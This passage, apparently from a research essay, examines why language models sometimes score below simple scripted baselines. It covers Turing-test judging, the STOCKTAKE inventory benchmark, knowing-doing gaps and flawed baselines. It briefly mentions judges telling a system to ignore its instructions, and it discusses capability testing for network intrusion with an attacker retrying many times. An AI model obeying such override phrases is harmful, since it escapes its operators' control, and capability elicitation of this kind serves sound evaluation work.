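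That may also help explain why GPT-4o finished below ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The gap is less than two points, with a standard error of about five, so the two effectively tied. GPT-4o can hold a better conversation than ELIZA, but the judges were looking for signs of a person, and a polished answer can be a sign of a machine. The persona prompt doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person, without any change to the model.

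ELIZA had also matched newer systems in an earlier test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports pass rates of 22% for ELIZA, 20% for the best GPT-3.5 prompt and 21% for GPT-4 with a basic prompt. The paper criticizes a large public Turing test partly for lacking such a baseline, which left open the possibility that participants were simply inattentive.

A judge who can spot ELIZA may still fail to spot a modern model. In the 2025 test, judges made small talk in 61% of games. The few who said something strange, or told the system to ignore its instructions, were the most accurate.

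## Why can a capable model lose to a simple rule?

Counting DeepSeek-R1's invalid replies is enough to find one cause of its poor chess score. It is harder to find out why a model runs a business badly. A manager who runs out of stock may have missed the signs of trouble, or may have seen them and ordered the wrong amount. Sagar Deb and Ashwanth Krishnan built the inventory simulation *STOCKTAKE* to distinguish these two failures.

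### Twenty-six weeks with six hidden conditions

The model manages the stock of one product for an electronics importer. It starts with 80 units, and customers want about 20 a week. Each week it reads a report, then decides how many units to order, by which route and from which supplier. It must also write down its reasons before the simulation continues.

Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal normally costs about $4 and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, but is limited to 20 units a week. Each missed sale costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. Air freight is therefore worth its higher price when it prevents a missed sale, but not when a sea shipment would have arrived in time. The aim is to minimize total cost over 26 weeks.

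Six conditions change during the run: demand, the cheapest supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. The model observes only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth, unless it pays for a report on the canal or the supplier. Some symptoms are ambiguous. For instance, canal traffic collapses in both a real closure and a false alarm, and the two look identical for the first week. Every model and script faces the same shocks on a given seed.

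The floor is a textbook base-stock rule, which orders enough each week to bring the stock back up to a fixed target:

```
target = mu * L + z * sigma * sqrt(L)
       = 20 * 4 + 1.67 * 4 * 2
       = about 93 units

order  = target - units in stock or on the way
         (or 0 if that is negative)
```

Here mu is average weekly demand and sigma is its standard deviation. L is four weeks: the three-week voyage plus the week until the next order. The first part of the formula covers average demand over those four weeks, and the second adds a safety margin, whose size depends on z. Since a missed sale costs $20 and a leftover unit costs $1, z is chosen so that there is enough stock about 95% of the time (20/21).

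The rule always orders from the same supplier, ships through Suez, and does not respond to any warning signs. In week 10 of seed 1, it had 65 units in stock or on the way, so it ordered 28. A promotion had raised demand, and the rule ended the week two units short, which cost $40.

### An oracle that sees only what the model sees

The upper reference is a program that keeps a probability for every possible state of each hidden condition and uses Bayes' rule to update these from the weekly report. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and chooses the action that is cheapest overall.

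Unlike RetailBench's oracle, the *STOCKTAKE* oracle gets the same reports as the model and never sees the hidden conditions. Its one advantage is that it knows the simulator's true probabilities, such as how often congestion starts and how long it tends to last, while the model gets only a description in words. That may explain part of the gap between a model and the oracle, but it can't explain a loss to the base-stock rule, which doesn't use those probabilities.

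On seed 1, the base-stock rule spent $9,101, Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, and the oracle averaged $6,932 over 20 runs. The model's skill score is therefore (9,101 - 8,539) / (9,101 - 6,932) = 562/2,169, or about 0.26, which means that compared with the rule, it saved about a quarter as much as the oracle did.

### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 seeds in July 2026. To measure diagnosis, they had a small language model read each week's written reasons and list the conditions named as current problems. They compared these lists with the 283 periods of trouble across the seeds.

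| Model | Average skill | Seeds on which it beat the rule | Problems it named | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 88% | 0.40 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 88% | 0.42 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | -0.13 | 21 of 50 | 87% | 0.32 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | -0.23 | 28 of 50 | 84% | 0.32 weeks |

All four models named between 84% and 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began. The two with negative skill were slightly quicker to name them than the other two. Such similar detection rates can hardly explain a difference of 0.85 in skill, so Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models differ mainly in how they respond to a problem after naming it.

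Claude Sonnet 5 ordered too little on seed 1. In week 16 it noticed that the port was becoming congested and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it again ordered nothing, reasoning that 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had noticed earlier. It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

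DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure on seed 25. It identified the closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered another 80 units when 117 were already in transit. Together, those units were nearly ten weeks' supply. It was still paying for these precautions after the canal reopened, and it finished with a skill of -1.45.

The other runs contain both kinds of mistake. On the nine seeds where Claude Sonnet 5 had negative skill, it spent more on air freight than the amount it lost by. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. On 87% of the seeds with a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate, although the spikes appeared in its written reasons.

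### How strong is the case against the models' decisions?

The detection rate ignores false alarms, so a script that wrote "all six conditions are bad" every week would detect every problem with no delay. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have been quick partly because they reported more problems, and paying to fix a problem that doesn't exist is a failure of diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have mostly avoided this, since about nine in ten of its air orders on its losing seeds came during a real disruption. But Deb and Krishnan made this count only for the two models with positive skill. For the two that did worse than the rule on average, the explanation rests on reading individual runs.

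Naming a problem is also easier than judging how long it will last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's large orders would have made more sense if the canal had stayed closed for months, so its mistake may have been overestimating how long the closure would last. The detection rate still counts its diagnosis as correct.

Models ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem, but in only 11% to 19% of the weeks when they had missed one. These figures aren't direct evidence of bad decisions. Severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to empty the shelves, so the higher rate partly reflects how bad those weeks were. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

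Each model ran only once on each seed. The wins by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are too consistent to be luck, but the losses are less certain. Two equally good systems would often split 50 seeds as unevenly as 21 to 29. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the rule on more than half of the seeds, but large losses on some of the others pulled its average below zero. It is safer to conclude that the two losing models gained no reliable advantage from warning signs that the rule ignores.

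Finally, a model's written reasons may leave out information that the model has, which would make the detection rates in *STOCKTAKE* too low. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) asked three open-weight models about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card, and trained simple classifiers to predict the same facts from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tests. However, a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it.

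### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice

Researchers call this failure the knowing-doing gap, and it is easier to measure in tasks where the best action is known. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma2 27B, a mid-size model, a set of buttons with different average rewards and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. They asked it to follow UCB, a standard algorithm that takes each button's average reward so far, adds a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, and picks the button with the highest total.

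The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when the calculation was correct, the model chose the button it favoured 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it almost matched UCB. Its main weakness was therefore that it explored too little, which a few scripted moves could largely fix.

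Smaller models may fail at the calculation itself. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, which reasoned correctly on only 13.7% of steps and acted on its correct reasoning 41.6% of the time. Training the model to read research papers more efficiently raised these figures to 16.5% and 50.3%, but reasoning remained its bigger problem.

Letting a model reason before it acts seems to narrow the gap. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze. They estimated the model's beliefs and preferences, then split the estimated loss from each move into two parts:

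```
loss = value lost by not taking the best move, given its beliefs
     + value it could gain by knowing its true position
```

Reasoning reduced the first part from 0.467 to 0.268 but raised the second from 0.214 to 0.314, so the total fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. These figures depend on a rough model of the agent's preferences. That model predicted just 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four directions.

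*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) most clearly separates reading from deciding. Models received a log of events and an ordered list of rules, and had to choose which action to take. They also answered separate questions about the facts in the log. In one set of 1,200 cases, the facts covered by these questions were enough to determine the right action.

JEV, a fast model that picks from a list without writing out its reasoning, chose correctly in 79.1% of these cases. It was right every time when it was given only the facts. It also answered the factual questions almost perfectly, and a program that applied the rules to those answers was right 99.6% of the time. JEV could read the log and apply the rules separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once.

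By contrast, most of the errors made by GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before answering, came from misreading the log. It was right 92.8% of the time when given the log and 100% of the time when given only the facts. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and reminding it of its own factual answers barely helped.

A headline figure from the same work appears to contradict this, but it depends on an answer key that didn't list every good action. In a much larger test drawn from existing benchmarks, 85% of the GPT-6.1 actions marked wrong came after it had answered every factual question correctly. When Li and colleagues replayed such cases in three simulators, the action marked wrong was just as good as the listed one in 34% of cases in ALFWorld and 96% in TextWorld, a set of text games. Researchers who find a gap between knowing and doing should therefore check whether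 the actions marked wrong were actually worse than the listed ones.

Agents that have to find their own evidence often fail earlier. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must first confirm that the charge is a duplicate. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to approve, block or defer them, but succeeded 60.3% of the time when it had to gather the evidence and then take a single action. Agents often acted before they had the evidence they needed, but once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. *STOCKTAKE* puts most of the evidence in the weekly report, so agents have fewer chances to fail this way.

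### Did the model know the rule?

A model can also lose because the script's author knew something that the prompt leaves out. The *STOCKTAKE* prompt lists the costs, delivery times, available actions and rough demand of 20 units a week, but it gives no advice on strategy, such as the base-stock formula. The formula was probably in the models' training data, but they would have to recall it unprompted and apply it without a tool for running calculations.

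One way to test this explanation is to give the model the rule, as *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 stock-ordering problems. The paper's base-stock rule also limits the size of each order. The table shows results for Grok 4.1 Fast when deliveries always take four periods. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with nothing left over.

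| Who decides the order | Artificial demand | Real clothing sales |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.536 | 0.302 |
| Model alone | 0.317 | 0.156 |
| Model, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.547 | 0.292 |
| Rule, using the model's forecasts | 0.556 | 0.309 |

On its own, the model did much worse than the rule, but it caught up when its prompt included the rule's formula and recommendation. The rule did at least as well with the model's forecasts as with its own averages of past sales, so the model scored low because it was bad at turning forecasts into orders, not because its forecasts were poor.

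Another model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, hardly adjusted its orders to the costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as a leftover unit, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. With the rule, the share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60%.

Gemini also misdiagnosed changes in demand. In one case, demand varied randomly around 100 units. After one period with demand of 145, the model decided that demand had risen permanently and forecast 145 to 150. Demand in the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The detection rate in *STOCKTAKE* does not count false alarms like this one.

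When some orders never arrived, the models did better than the rule. In one such case, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in transit. Gemini correctly treated several shipments as lost and ordered 210 units. Claude Sonnet 5 made a mistake similar to the rule's on seed 1, when it relied on units that were stuck outside the port.

Newer models can write excellent ordering rules. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol full mathematical descriptions of inventory problems and a tool for running Python. On average, the model's rules matched or beat the best methods in the papers the problems came from. So a model that loses when it places each order itself might win by writing a program to place them.

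*SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach on InventoryBench. Its system uses a language model only during design, and ordinary code places the orders. The system scored 0.631, compared with 0.538 for the best published method, which calls a language model every period. But most of the gain came from the researchers' own forecasting and ordering code, which scored 0.618 without the language model's contributions.

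### Broken replies and runs that end too soon

All 200 runs in *STOCKTAKE* reached week 26, so crashes and step limits don't explain the losses there. In other benchmarks, crashes and step limits can account for much of a low score.

Failure labels can be hard to interpret. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks, reports tool failures in 95.4% of unsuccessful runs and invalid formats in 75.0%, and many runs had both. But its "tool failures" include missing or incorrect calendar entries, which a bad decision could cause as easily as a faulty connection. It is more useful to check whether an unclear format caused a functionally correct answer to fail, which is an item on the checklist in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026).

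Researchers can check whether a model ran out of steps by raising the limit. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising clinical evidence, did this for 24 tasks on which at least one agent had reached the limit of 40 messages. With 80 messages, Muse Glimmer scored 0.569, about the same as Nemotron 3.5 Super's 0.562 with 40. Muse Glimmer was already ahead on the 16 tasks where no agent ran out of messages. The original ranking therefore depended on the limit.

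More steps help only up to a point. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, raising the limit from five tool calls to ten increased success, but raising it to 15 made little difference. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asks agents to build a cheap tool that can do a language model's job. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs for using up their budget. Without this limit, some agents improved a lot, but most runs still scored below the language model.

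### What to check when a model falls below a script

The easiest checks should come first, because an invalid reply or a run that ended early can look like bad judgment in later checks.

1. **Repeat the comparison.** Run the model several times on the same seeds as the script, and look at total costs as well as average skill. The loss may disappear.
2. **Read the worst runs.** Count the invalid replies, failed tool calls and correct answers in the wrong format. If there are many, fix the interface and run the test again.
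3. **Look for runs that hit a limit.** Double the limit for those runs. If the scores barely change, the limit wasn't the main problem.
4. **Share what the script's author knew.** Put the rule and its numbers in the prompt. If the model catches up, it had been missing the rule or failing to apply it unprompted.
5. **Supply the true hidden facts.** In *STOCKTAKE*, this would mean telling the model each week whether the port is congested. If it still loses, it is probably making poor decisions. If it improves, it may have misread the evidence or failed to bring it together.
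6. **Let code act on the model's own beliefs.** Ask the model what is happening, and have a program choose the action from its answers. If this works much better than letting the model choose, the model understood the situation well enough and the fault lies in how it decides. If the program also does badly, check whether the model's answers were wrong or left out something that the decision needed.

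## When does the baseline itself mislead?

A gap between a model's score and a baseline's can come from a flaw in the baseline. A baseline that is too weak makes almost any result look like progress, and one with unfair help can make a good model look incompetent. Weak baselines are a long-standing problem in other areas of machine learning, where some researchers have counted them in past work.

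### Untuned opponents

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles based on what people have chosen before. In the late 2010s, many papers reported that neural networks did this better than older methods. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce 18 of these papers from four leading conferences. They succeeded with only seven. Simple methods, many of which recommend items similar to the ones the user already likes, often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

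The original papers reached the opposite result largely because of tuning. A similarity method has settings, such as how many similar items to consider, and a bad choice can make it much less accurate. Most of the papers reported too little to tell whether anyone had tuned the older methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method on each dataset.

Some papers also left out the most obvious baseline. The paper on CMN, a network that recommends items, didn't compare it with recommending the most popular items to everyone. On one dataset, that baseline put the right item among its top five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for CMN.

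Papers also reuse weak baselines from earlier work. Several used a network called NCF as their state-of-the-art reference, although tuned simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and a linear model beat it on the other. A new network can outscore NCF and still be worse than a method from years earlier, a result Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call "phantom progress".

Nobody knows how the 11 papers that could not be reproduced would have fared against simple methods. But a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), similarly found that simple methods outperformed 11 of 12 reproducible neural networks.

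### Faster than what?

Engineers simulate the flow of air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change across space and time. A standard solver divides the space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Neural networks can approximate the answer quickly, and many papers report speed-ups of a hundred or a thousand times.

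McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid-related equations. In their judgement, 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a fair one, and two were doubtful. They applied two rules:

1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Use a standard solver that is efficient for the equation in question.

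Papers often break the first rule by timing the network against the very accurate solver that produced its training data. The network is less accurate, so a fair test would coarsen the solver's grid until the two are equally accurate. Otherwise, the measured speedup could come from the lower accuracy alone, since the solver itself runs many times faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. DeepONet, a well-known network, went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower. The Fourier Neural Operator was still faster than its baseline, but by a factor of 7 instead of about 1,000. McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers and fairly simple geometries, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Papers with fair baselines also tended to report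 smaller gains, which suggests that the largest speed-ups deserve the most suspicion.

### Is it still happening?

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models that predict how cells respond when researchers alter one or two genes. None beat deliberately simple baselines. Some of these models do better on the measures used in several newer benchmarks. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open and recommends choosing measures according to the intended use.

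In language-model research, a baseline can also mislead when it is the same model before extra training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning, a training method meant to improve reasoning. The gains didn't hold up, because the papers had reported scores for the starting models well below those previously published.

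Building a strong baseline used to take a specialist's time, but a language model can now do much of the work. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers that had introduced deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline program for each task. The programs had 30 minutes to run and used no graphics processor, pretrained networks or calls to a language model.

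Each baseline received a skill score, with a trivial predictor (such as always giving the average) as the floor and the published method as the upper reference. The median score was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. The baselines weren't all simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. Claude could often see the published score in the task's documentation, which gave it a target. Like any skill score, the 95.5% depends on the choice of floor, just as the number of successful trading models depended on the reference.

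### A script with the answers in view

A baseline can also be unfairly strong. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores the answer to every test case. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that such a table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Losing to it is not evidence that a model is weak, because the table already contains the answers.

Milder versions are harder to notice. Suppose a programmer at the refund company writes 20 different rules, runs them all on the 100 test cases and keeps the best. If each rule is really right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 64% on average, by luck. It would beat the model's 60%, but would probably be right only about 55% of the time on next month's customers. The programmer can avoid this by choosing the rule on other cases, as CEO Arena did when it picked its rule in separate simulations.

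The same mistake can favour the model. In two of the seven recommender papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reran, the code used the test set to decide how long to train the network.

Hand-written shortcuts can also make a baseline's score misleading. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, and in 2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with 35.8%. STeP uses a language model, but its developers also wrote fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it adds "/user/" and the name to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. *AI Agents That Matter* accepts that these shortcuts suited the developers' purpose, but warns that the score would mislead someone choosing an agent for the real web.

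A benchmark can guard against agents and scripts that overfit its tasks by holding back material that nobody saw while building them. What it should hold back depends on the claim being tested: new questions are enough for a claim about one fixed kind of question, but a claim about web browsing in general requires new kinds of task. *AI Agents That Matter* examined 17 agent benchmarks and found suitable held-back material, or a plan for it, in only five.

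Held-back cases don't help if the same person wrote the answers and the script. The refund policy might leave it unclear whether a late parcel counts as faulty. If that person decides that it does and writes the script accordingly, the script will match the answer key on every such case, including new ones. A model that reads the policy the other way will lose points for a reasonable interpretation. The company could ask a second programmer to write a script using only the material the model receives. The difference between the two scripts' scores would show roughly how much the first script gained from inside knowledge.

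### One task or many

Even when a script has no inside knowledge, one could argue that a general-purpose model that nearly matches it has done something more impressive. The script does only the task it was built for, while the model had no training for that task and could do thousands of others. Patrol, for example, completed every chore in ALFWorld but can't sell a train ticket.

A company that only needs to sell tickets can reasonably disregard a model's other abilities, such as writing poetry. If a script is more accurate and cheaper, those abilities are no reason to buy the model.

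Both sides are right, because the objection concerns model evaluation and the reply concerns downstream evaluation. *AI Agents That Matter* draws this distinction. Model evaluation addresses the scientific question of what makes systems better, while downstream evaluation helps someone decide what to use in a product.

One benchmark often can't serve both research on models and product development. NovelQA tests models on long novels and asks all the questions about a novel at once. A system that retrieves only the relevant passages then costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and in that case the retrieval system costs less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy. The benchmark is suitable for studying models but would mislead a company that wanted to build a chatbot for readers.

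For a buyer, whether a script or a model is the better choice often depends on volume. Suppose a refund script costs $5,000 to write and almost nothing to run, while an equally accurate model costs five cents a case and needs no setup. The script becomes cheaper after 100,000 cases. But a company with 40 different clerical jobs of 2,000 cases each would pay $200,000 for scripts and $4,000 for the model.

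McGreivy and Hakim recommend a calculation like this for neural equation solvers, where the network is the one with the large initial cost:

```
runs needed = (cost of training data + cost of training)
              / (cost of one standard run * (1 - 1/speed-up))
```

If the data and training take 900 hours, a standard run takes one hour, and the network is ten times faster, the network starts saving time overall after 1,000 runs.

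In that field, unlike in agent benchmarks, the baseline is also often more general than the system being tested. Developers train the network for one narrow class of problem, while the baseline is often a general software package that gives up some speed to handle many equations reliably. McGreivy and Hakim therefore warn that the comparison may overstate the network's advantage.

The objection is also weaker for models that developers have trained on the kind of task in the benchmark, such as the ALFWorld agents and the fine-tuned kiosk models. Patrol's perfect score counts against ALFWorld's construct validity, however narrow Patrol is.

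### Baselines that contain a language model

Some simple baselines use a language model and simplify something else. They are easy to confuse with scripts but test a different part of the system.

| Baseline | What it leaves out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The language model | Does the task need a model at all? |
| Plain retries | The elaborate harness | Does the harness add anything to the model? |
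| Hyperparameter search only | Changes to the method's structure | Does the agent do more than adjust settings? |

*AI Agents That Matter* compared three elaborate agents with three simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. The agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, used the tests to debug their code, explore alternatives or reflect on mistakes. The simplest baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. A second, "warming", did the same but made the output a little more random each time. A third started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after failures.

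Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Most of these runs used GPT-4 in 2024 on short problems, so debugging and reflection may well help on harder ones. But the papers that introduced the agents didn't test these baselines, so their results couldn't show whether the designs did anything that repetition couldn't.

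We can infer little about GPT-4's ability to program from this result, because the agents and the baseline both relied mostly on GPT-4. The problem here is with the harnesses, whereas it would have been with HumanEval if a script with no model had matched the agents.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found something similar in systems that have a language model write programs, then give some of them back to it to improve. It compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did at least as well on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts are rough.

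When two systems use different prompts, a difference in their results may come from the prompts. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. It reached the best previously reported result in all three runs with these hints, but in one of three with a plainer prompt. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave every method the same prompt.

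The last row of the table comes from Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), *Automating ML for Science*. They gave coding agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks and 12 hours on eight high-end processors to improve them. Much of the agents' work was ordinary engineering, so a sceptic might suspect that adjusting the models' settings would have achieved the same result.

Zhong and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks with the same budget, but allowed it only to run standard search algorithms over the existing hyperparameters (settings). It couldn't change the network's design or the quantity that training minimises. The table shows the percentage improvement over the published model.

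| Benchmark | Unrestricted agent, mean of four runs | Hyperparameter search only |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying changes in starlight (ATAT) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DNA activity (DART-Eval) | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Dark-matter signals (TIDMAD) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Chemical mixtures (CheMixHub) | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Images of Mars (Mars-Bench) | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| Electricity grids (PFDelta) | 47.9 | 4.6 |

Searching the settings recovers nearly half of the unrestricted agent's gain on two benchmarks and about a tenth on the last three. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced the published object detector with a better one, which a search over the old detector's settings could not have done. The difference on ATAT is too small to mean anything, because the agent's four runs there ranged from -0.3 to 0.9. The settings search has only one result per benchmark, but on four of the other five benchmarks, the gap between the search and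 the agent is much larger than the spread between the agent's runs. The exception is PFDelta, where the agent's gains ranged from 29.4% to 65.3%, though even the lowest was well above the search's 4.6%.

### A low score isn't an upper limit

A model that scores below a baseline has done so under one set of conditions. A different prompt, better tools or more attempts might raise its score, sometimes enough to beat the baseline.

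Zhong and colleagues also told two of their agents to read the scientific literature first, keep the processors busy and check every hour whether they were stuck making small adjustments. With these instructions, Codex running GPT-5.4 went from 1.3% worse than the published model to 17.9% better on a forest-carbon benchmark. On a mineral-classification benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 3.8% worse to 7.0% better, but Codex went from 4.8% better to 10.0% worse. Single runs vary, so chance may explain part of each change, but neither agent's first score was the best it could achieve.

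*AI Agents That Matter* cites older and larger jumps. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. On another set of hard programming problems, simple feedback from people raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0% to over 86%.

A company choosing refund software can usually ignore this difference. If the model loses to the script in the set-up the company can afford, the company should use the script. But it matters a great deal when a developer uses a test to rule out a dangerous capability.

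Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into computer networks. An ordinary scanning script gets into 12 of 100 test networks, and the model gets into five. The model could still add danger, because its five may include networks that the script can't enter. An attacker could also let the model run the script and take over where the script gets stuck, so the developer should compare the script alone with the script and model together.

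Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds at some step once in 200 attempts will look incapable in a test that allows only one, but it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. That may be good enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and loses little when one fails.

A score below a script's gives little reassurance that a model lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to raise it. They can give the model good tools, many attempts and help from an expert, and report how much each addition raised the score. If the score still stays near zero, the evidence that the model lacks the ability is much stronger, though someone could still find a method that the testers missed.

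### What to report about a baseline

Researchers tend to mention a comparison when their method wins. Of the 76 papers claiming to beat a standard equation solver, 80% put the claim in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 papers on a kind of neural solver that specialists know to be slower than standard ones, and only 8% of the abstracts mentioned how its speed or compute use compared with a standard solver's.

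The Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks whether a benchmark reports trivial agents at all. McGreivy and Hakim go further and ask papers to explain, in a separate passage, how they chose their baselines and why the comparison is fair. For a scripted baseline, that passage should cover:

1. What the script does, with its code.
2. Which other baselines the researchers tried, and their scores. If they aren't sure that they found a strong one, they should say so.
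3. Who wrote the script, and whether that person had seen the test cases or written the answers.
4. Everything the script can read that the models can't, and the reverse.
5. Which cases the researchers used to tune the script, and how much effort went into tuning each side.
6. The prompts, tools, attempts and time limits that each model had, and what the researchers did to raise its score.
7. Results for each type of case and each repeated run, including the ones where the script wins.
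8. What each system costs to set up and to run.

Answering these questions honestly will sometimes make a new method look worse. McGreivy and Hakim therefore argue that reviewers should be willing to reject a paper for a poor comparison, but not because its method fails to beat the baseline.
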